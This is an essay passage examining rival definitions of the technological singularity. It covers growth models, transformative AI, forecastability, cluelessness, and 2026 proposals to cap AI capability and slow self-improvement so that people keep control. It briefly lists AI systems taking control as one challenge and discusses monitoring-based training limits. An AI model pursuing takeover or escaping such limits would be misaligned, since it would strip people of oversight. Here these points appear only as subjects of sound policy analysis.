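Hanson wrote that the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of two earlier jumps, and the estimates of output before modern times are very rough. The projection also depends on the fitted doubling time for industry. World output has recently taken more like twenty years to double, and applying the same factors to that figure gives a doubling time of one to two months for the new mode.

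Hanson forecast a great transition, which he treated as one of a series. He thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause, but the projected growth rate doesn't depend on that guess. If output started doubling every month, statisticians would notice within a few months, whether or not anyone had expected it.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean that advances in computing and AI cross some boundary after which economic growth rises sharply. He too compares this to passing an event horizon, but his horizon is the point where machines leave no room for human intervention, not the point where we can no longer predict what comes next.

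Nordhaus argues that better computers cannot speed up the whole economy unless information can replace other things easily enough. Consumers need food as well as information, and factories need materials and energy as well as software. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on information, and its price falls to a hundredth of its old level relative to everything else. If they readily replace other goods with information (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5), information's share of their spending rises to 53 percent. If they do so reluctantly (an elasticity of 0.5), its share falls to 1 percent, and growth then depends on everything else.

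To see which case is closer to the truth, Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Goods whose relative prices fell generally took a smaller share of spending, which suggests that consumers don't readily substitute cheaper goods for others. This counts against consumer demand as a route to faster growth, though he holds that unlimited growth would have to come from production. In production, even steady innovation can make growth accelerate if machines replace labor easily enough. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly increased, and growth sped up although the rate of innovation stayed the same.

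That model gives six predictions about which way economic data should move. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Nordhaus found that the best estimates contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he concluded there would be no economic singularity before 2100.

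These results are good evidence that no such singularity was under way in the early 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because Nordhaus measured how easily people had replaced labor and goods with earlier computers. A machine that could do an accountant's entire job might replace labor far more easily than a spreadsheet did. But the tests can be repeated every year with new data, without scoring any forecasts, and Nordhaus hoped they would provide a running scoreboard.

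### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids the question of whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, which may have no clear answer when the machine is very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

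Because historians may take decades to recognize such a transition, Karnofsky also gave more concrete versions. In one, AI can do, without human help and at a similar cost, the work that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016. An economist could test this by checking what machines can do and what they cost, even if employers had not yet replaced anyone.

In "The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence," Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected that people were using "transformative" for very different amounts of change, and they distinguished three levels. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of society, such as warfare, in a way that is practically irreversible. Transformative AI changes most of the important aspects of life in this way, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural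 or industrial revolution, so only this level matches Karnofsky's use of the word.

Like the unknowability criterion, these definitions identify a singularity by its effect, so they leave open how capable the machines are and how they came about. But the effect is a change in how people live and work rather than in what forecasters can predict.

### Two test cases

We can see how far the definitions differ by applying them to two imaginary cases. In the first, people foresee the arrival of superintelligence. In the second, the future is unpredictable even though nobody invents anything.

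Hanson attempted such foresight for the first case in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a world where engineers can scan human brains and run them on computers. He calls the resulting minds ems. Because employers can copy a good worker cheaply, he argues, competition will push an em's wages down to about the cost of running it. He expects most ems to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Many will think about a thousand times faster than we do, so even short communication delays will matter to them, and they will crowd into a few very dense cities. The economy will double every month or so, and the whole age may last only a year or two by the calendar.

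The book shows that ordinary economics and physics can yield specific claims about a very strange society, but not that those claims will come true. They all depend on brain scanning arriving before other forms of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. Ems are also fast copies of human minds, and Hanson says little about the minds that might come after them, so he doesn't really test whether we can foresee the effects of minds far greater than ours.

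Suppose a book of this kind correctly describes, twenty years ahead, how fast the economy will grow after superintelligence, where people and machines will live and who will own what. Machines design better machines until they far surpass us, output doubles every month, and almost nothing about daily life stays the same. The book fails to predict the details, such as which inventions come first.

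In the second case, a country goes through fifty years of coups, civil wars and new religions. The best forecasters try hard to predict its rulers, laws, borders and alliances, but never do better than the long-run frequencies. People still farm, build and travel with the tools their grandparents used, and the economy hardly grows.

| Definition of a singularity | What we would look for | Foreseen superintelligence | Unpredictable half-century |
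|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability alone | The best forecasters lose their skill | No | Yes |
| Unpredictability together with superintelligence and acceleration | All three at once | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, up to superintelligence | Yes | No |
| Infinite intelligence in finite time | Nothing we could observe | No | No |
| Accelerating change | Technology improves ever faster and transforms life | Yes | No |
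| Jump in economic growth | Output doubles many times faster than before | Yes | No |
| Transformative AI | AI causes change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Yes | No |

If unpredictability were the only criterion, the fifty years of civil war would wrongly count as a singularity, as would the fall of communism. Eden's definition avoids this error by also requiring superintelligence and acceleration, but it still excludes the foreseen transition solely because forecasters predicted it well.

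The intelligence explosion, accelerating change, growth and transformative AI definitions agree about the first case because all the changes in it happen together. They can easily disagree when the changes happen separately. In Hanson's em economy, output could double every month without any mind being cleverer than the cleverest human, so growth would jump without superintelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 are a real example, because discovery in one field sped up dramatically while most of the economy carried on as usual. Someone who defines the singularity by accelerating discovery therefore has more reason to say that it has begun than someone who defines it by economic growth.

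### What is lost without foresight

In his 1998 reply to Damien Broderick, Vinge explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" for its use in physics and mathematical modeling, where it means "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. When another commentator, Peter McCluskey, proposed calling the event "the transcendence," Vinge liked the name and agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity."

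The rival definitions leave out this idea of a failing model, and the omission can matter. Suppose output doubles every month in two different worlds. In one, firms compete, prices respond to supply and demand, and an economist from today could soon make sense of the news. In the other, minds merge, split and share memories, and it is no longer clear what counts as a buyer or a seller. Hanson's growth rates are the same in both worlds, and both could follow from the same intelligence explosion. Knowing that growth had reached this rate, or that an intelligence explosion had happened, would therefore give us little idea of whether economics was still useful.

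Kurzweil's definition has a related weakness. A curve for the price of computing doesn't show what people will do with the computers, but its smoothness may lead us to expect the rest of the future to be equally smooth. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution gives us a rough idea of how much will change, but not of whether the ideas we use to understand society will still apply afterward.

But whether a model's failure counts as a singularity depends on which model fails. Von Foerster's smooth, simple formula failed, and demographers now need a more complicated description that includes contraception, schooling and the cost of raising children. Yet nobody calls the fall in birth rates a singularity. Vinge presumably meant the failure of a much broader model, such as our whole picture of a world in which humans are the cleverest agents.

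If we name a specific model, we can also say that it has failed without asking what anyone foresaw. If output had kept doubling every 909 years, as in Hanson's farming mode, it would have grown by less than half between 1500 and 2000. By most estimates, it grew more than a hundredfold. The old model failed, whether or not anyone in 1500 predicted the faster growth. A definition based on growth therefore captures part of what Vinge wanted, since a jump in growth is a break with an earlier trend.

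Vinge himself suggested signs of this kind in 1998, all of which we can look for without scoring forecasts. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to jobs moving between industries. Another was that the best research organizations would stop running short of scientists and engineers. He also thought it would be striking if people began to build the largest computer systems by methods closer to biology than to ordinary engineering, and to describe those systems as they would animals. Today's neural networks, which developers train rather than program line by line, arguably fit that description.

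The definitions that omit foresight cannot express the stronger claim that nobody could find a working replacement for the failed model in advance. But Vinge's explanation of the word doesn't include that claim either. He said a more complicated description would be necessary, and if one exists, someone might work it out beforehand.

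## If the future could not be foreseen, could anyone plan for it?

In his 1998 commentary, Bostrom pointed out that people who believe nobody can predict anything about the world after superintelligence would have no reason to try to make the transition go well. They could not tell how anything they did now would affect that world, so they would have no reason to expect spending on safety research to improve it.

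Few people seem to really hold the event horizon thesis in its strict form. Anyone who campaigns for a safer or faster transition assumes some connection between what people do beforehand and what happens later. The thesis could still be true, since a true belief can have unwelcome consequences.

Bostrom's argument also leaves a person with one kind of reason, concern for the years before the transition. If life is good now, ten more years of it are worth having, and she knows of nothing later that would outweigh them. Under the strict thesis, even a patient who will die of an incurable disease during the delay can't expect superintelligence to bring a cure. Complete ignorance of the later world therefore seems to favor delay, provided she can ignore the delay's unknown effects on that world. Philosophers disagree about whether she can ignore those effects.

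### A mental block

In 1998, Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was a mental block that kept many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Sandberg had noticed that people often ended discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after a singularity, much as a believer might say that something is God's will. He thought this also made people feel helpless, because it made the transition seem all-powerful and inevitable.

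Nobody has proved the thesis that the world after a singularity is unpredictable, and wrongly giving up on studying that world would be much worse than wrongly continuing. If people continue and the thesis is true, some researchers waste their careers, but if people stop and it is false, they lose whatever influence they had over that world. Even someone who thinks the thesis is 90 percent likely therefore has a good reason to continue.

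Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999), an essay for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, describes another danger. Brand observed that people were treating the future decades ahead as unknowable, as if it lay beyond an event horizon. Under those conditions, haste becomes a virtue rather than a vice, and behavior that people once called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action."

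Selective accounting is one way this could happen. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion a year for five years from a system that will probably cause $100 billion of damage in year ten. If a singularity arrives in year six and nobody can know what follows, the calculation includes the earnings but not the damage. But it should also leave out any benefits that come after the singularity. A laboratory can't cite the diseases superintelligence will cure to justify rushing toward it while dismissing the dangers as unknowable. So the thesis favors haste only if people apply it to the harms and not the benefits. Brand himself recommended warning people early and building in correctives, which assumes that we can know something about what needs correcting.

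### Choosing without foreseeing

Vinge had called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the transition was slow, and he thought scenarios could help people decide which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest. He expected a slow transition to be "ever so much safer" and a very fast one during an arms race to be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states taking very big chances in the final hours, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good.

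Vinge tied the value of speculation to a slow transition, which is a little odd. He presumably meant that people would then have time to act on what they learned. But if the transition takes only hours, people can influence it only by acting beforehand, so foresight would matter at least as much.

We can often compare starting conditions without foreseeing what will follow from them. A beginner can't predict the moves in a game between two equally strong grandmasters, but she knows to bet on the one who starts with an extra queen. She knows this because people have played millions of games. Nobody has a record of past transitions to superintelligence, so Vinge's ranking rests on weaker evidence, such as the mistakes people make when they hurry.

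Some choices also do well in many different futures. Altman discussed one example, replacing old encryption, on a podcast with the investor Ben Horowitz on December 6, 2026. According to an edited Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Horowitz said that today's encryption relies on the limits of human intelligence. Nobody has proved it secure; people just haven't found a way to break it. Replacing it will take a lot of work, so organizations have reason to start early even if they don't know which machine will find a flaw, or when. But this precaution can backfire. Altman noted that researchers usually have to look for attacks to test a new system, and that those attacks often work on older systems too.

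An example with invented numbers shows when a planner needs to know the odds. A government must decide who may use the most advanced AI. In one possible future, the main danger is that a few people will seize power, and in the other, that many people will build terrible weapons. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Choice | If the danger is a seizure of power | If the danger is cheap weapons |
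|---|---|---|
| A few companies, with weak security | 20 | 50 |
| A few companies, with strong security | 30 | 60 |
| Everyone | 90 | 0 |
| Wait until the danger is clear, then choose | 85 | 55 |

Strong security scores 10 points higher than weak security in both futures, so the planner can choose it without knowing how likely each future is.

Choosing between strong security and access for everyone is different. If p is the chance that the danger is a seizure of power, access for everyone has an expected score of 90p, and a few companies with strong security have an expected score of 60 − 30p. Access for everyone is better if p is above 50 percent. If the planner can establish only that p is between 20 and 80 percent, access for everyone could be anywhere from 36 points worse to 36 points better, so she has no grounds for choosing either.

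Waiting loses her 5 points but avoids the problem, and it is the best choice whenever p is between about 8 and 92 percent. This works only if the danger becomes clear while she can still act. If waiting lost her 35 points, it would never be the best choice. A very fast transition could remove the option of waiting, which is another reason to prefer a slow one.

Now suppose the planner thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a future that isn't in the table because she hasn't thought of it. Strong security has a 10-point advantage over weak security in the listed futures, which now have a 60 percent chance, so they add 6 points to its expected lead. In the futures she hasn't thought of, strong security might be anywhere from 100 points better to 100 points worse, which adds or subtracts up to 40 points. Its expected lead could be anywhere from −34 to 46 points.

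If she assumes that the unknown effects are as likely to help as to harm, and by equal amounts, they cancel out and strong security is still 6 points ahead. If she thinks she has no basis for that assumption, she can no longer justify even the choice that seemed unaffected by uncertainty.

### Are we clueless about the consequences?

Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness." In a 2016 paper with that title, Hilary Greaves argued that our ignorance of distant consequences is sometimes harmless. Helping a stranger across the road delays traffic by a few seconds, which may eventually change which children are conceived, and one of them could become a tyrant. But refusing could just as easily have that effect. We have no reason to think either choice is more likely to produce a tyrant, so we can treat these possibilities as canceling out and act on the benefit we can foresee.

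Greaves thought that other cases were much harder. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also affect the size of the population, economic growth and politics for generations. These effects may matter more in total than the lives saved. We have specific reasons to expect some of them to be good and others to be bad, but we don't know how to weigh them against each other, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

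In a 2025 essay series, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness makes this problem much worse for anyone who wants to improve the world impartially, counting everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. Our actions have many effects we haven't thought of, and others we can describe only very roughly. DiGiovanni therefore thinks we shouldn't put a precise number on an action's total expected value. A range will usually include both gains and losses, like the planner's −34 to 46, so he thinks we should suspend judgment about which action is better overall. He extends this to strategies that many people consider robust, such as building up resources for others to use later, because they have unknown effects too.

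DiGiovanni's opponents reply that the planner has to do something, and that a careful best guess is better than none. In the example, she needs only to believe that strong security is, on average, less than 15 points worse in the futures she hasn't imagined. She might argue that keeping dangerous things away from thieves has usually helped, even when the danger came as a surprise. His side can answer that her experience comes from a tiny and unrepresentative part of what her choice could affect.

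The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person who can't justify a precise probability should use one anyway, and about how far experience can support guesses about effects she hasn't imagined. DiGiovanni's case seems strong if the aim is to maximize the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, but weaker if the aim is to keep people alive through the transition, which depends on events much closer to those we have experienced.

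Cluelessness is also different from being unable to predict events. A planner might forecast population, energy use and the number of wars after superintelligence quite accurately and still not know which of her options would be best overall. She might also have good reason to choose strong security over weak without being able to say which future in the table will happen. Greaves's examples don't involve superintelligence, so if cluelessness rules out planning, it does so for charities today and would have done so in 1900.

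### Preparing for challenges that have names

One practical response is to start work on problems people can already describe. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

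"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion," by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns mainly that people may have too little time to make decisions, even if they understand what is happening. This would be like technology keeping its historical pace while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper lists "grand challenges" that could arrive in quick succession, including AI systems taking control, a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space.

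Although a superintelligence that shares our goals might solve many of these problems for us, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some will arrive before such a system does, and that some solutions have to come early. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting now on measures such as spreading data centers across democratic countries, drafting rules for digital minds and building AI tools that help groups make decisions.

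MacAskill and Moorhouse include technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated among the challenges they list, and some of their preparations could help with those too. For example, a government that makes better decisions will probably handle any surprise better. Other recommendations depend more on which danger is greatest. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that power does not become concentrated, but they also warn that new technology will make it easier to engineer bioweapons. Of the choices in the table, this is the one a planner can't make without some idea of how likely each danger is.

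In March 2025 they forecast that AI would speed up research most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. The large number of mathematical results in 2026 fits the first part of the forecast. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so the test is incomplete, but a university that had used the forecast to plan for 2026 would have been better prepared than most.

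### Keeping the future predictable by choice

Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman called for a more direct solution on the December podcast, which was to limit AI's lead over people so that we could still understand the future and "make good predictions" about it. Altman added that things we can't understand may also be harder to control.

He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had published the proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

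That is too harsh if developers would have to stop at each threshold, but the limit is certainly meant to move. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limit could rise as safety measures become more trustworthy and "as human capabilities grow." According to 凤凰网, he thinks better explanations from machines, advances in biology or links between brains and computers could raise those capabilities. He wants to control the gap between AI and people. A person who became smarter along with the machines, as Moravec hoped to, would keep that gap small.

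Altman's sense of urgency comes partly from his feeling that the future is getting harder to predict. In 凤凰网's transcript, he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could roughly see 2025, but that he can't now make a confident prediction even about 2029. If so, the horizon has shrunk from twenty years to less than three. It still isn't a fixed date, because the last foreseeable year moved from 2020 to 2025 and perhaps a little beyond. His recollection is also weak evidence, since few forecasts made in 2000 about 2020 were scored, and the 1967 forecasts about 2000 that Albright checked were right less than half the time.

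OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on AI training based partly on perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a language model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If he means the natural logarithm, the model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," but he still wants developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better.

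Davidmanheim objects that the measure isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a log-perplexity of 1.4 per word. A model that divides each word into two tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides each word into three scores 0.47 and seems much more advanced. Measuring uncertainty per word or per character would largely fix this.

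More seriously, a limit on how smart each model is may not keep the future predictable. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century requires only that AI can replace human researchers in large enough numbers. According to 凤凰网, Altman himself describes swarms of ten thousand cooperating agents as another way to make AI more capable, and a limit on one model's perplexity wouldn't restrict a swarm's size. New discoveries would still upset forecasts, as Popper argued, even if no machine were smarter than a person.

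Limits on speed would address this more directly. Altman also wants them for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Landymore reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day OpenAI published its proposal. Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and was delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. These pauses are far shorter than the years governments usually need to write laws, but they leave some time to find problems before one model helps build the next.

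It is also unclear who would set a common limit. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to do it, while *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement among AI companies. Horowitz pointed out on the podcast that no company can stop alone, so a limit would require every leading laboratory in the world to cooperate.

Altman and Vinge both assume that a large enough gap in intelligence will make the future unpredictable to us. But Altman treats the size of the gap as something people can choose, so in his view they can avoid unpredictability. Under the strict form of the event horizon thesis, any superintelligence makes the future unknowable, so people could keep the future predictable only by not creating one. Altman's recommendation also depends on a forecast about the world after superintelligence, namely that people will understand and control it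 better if the gap is small.

The unknowability criterion has a strange consequence for the proposal. According to Stanciuc, Altman said on the podcast that we are "on the eve of the singularity." Suppose the limit works, AI cures most diseases and reorganizes the economy, and forecasters can still predict events several years ahead. Under the criterion, Altman would have prevented the singularity he announced, even though almost everything else he expected from it had happened.
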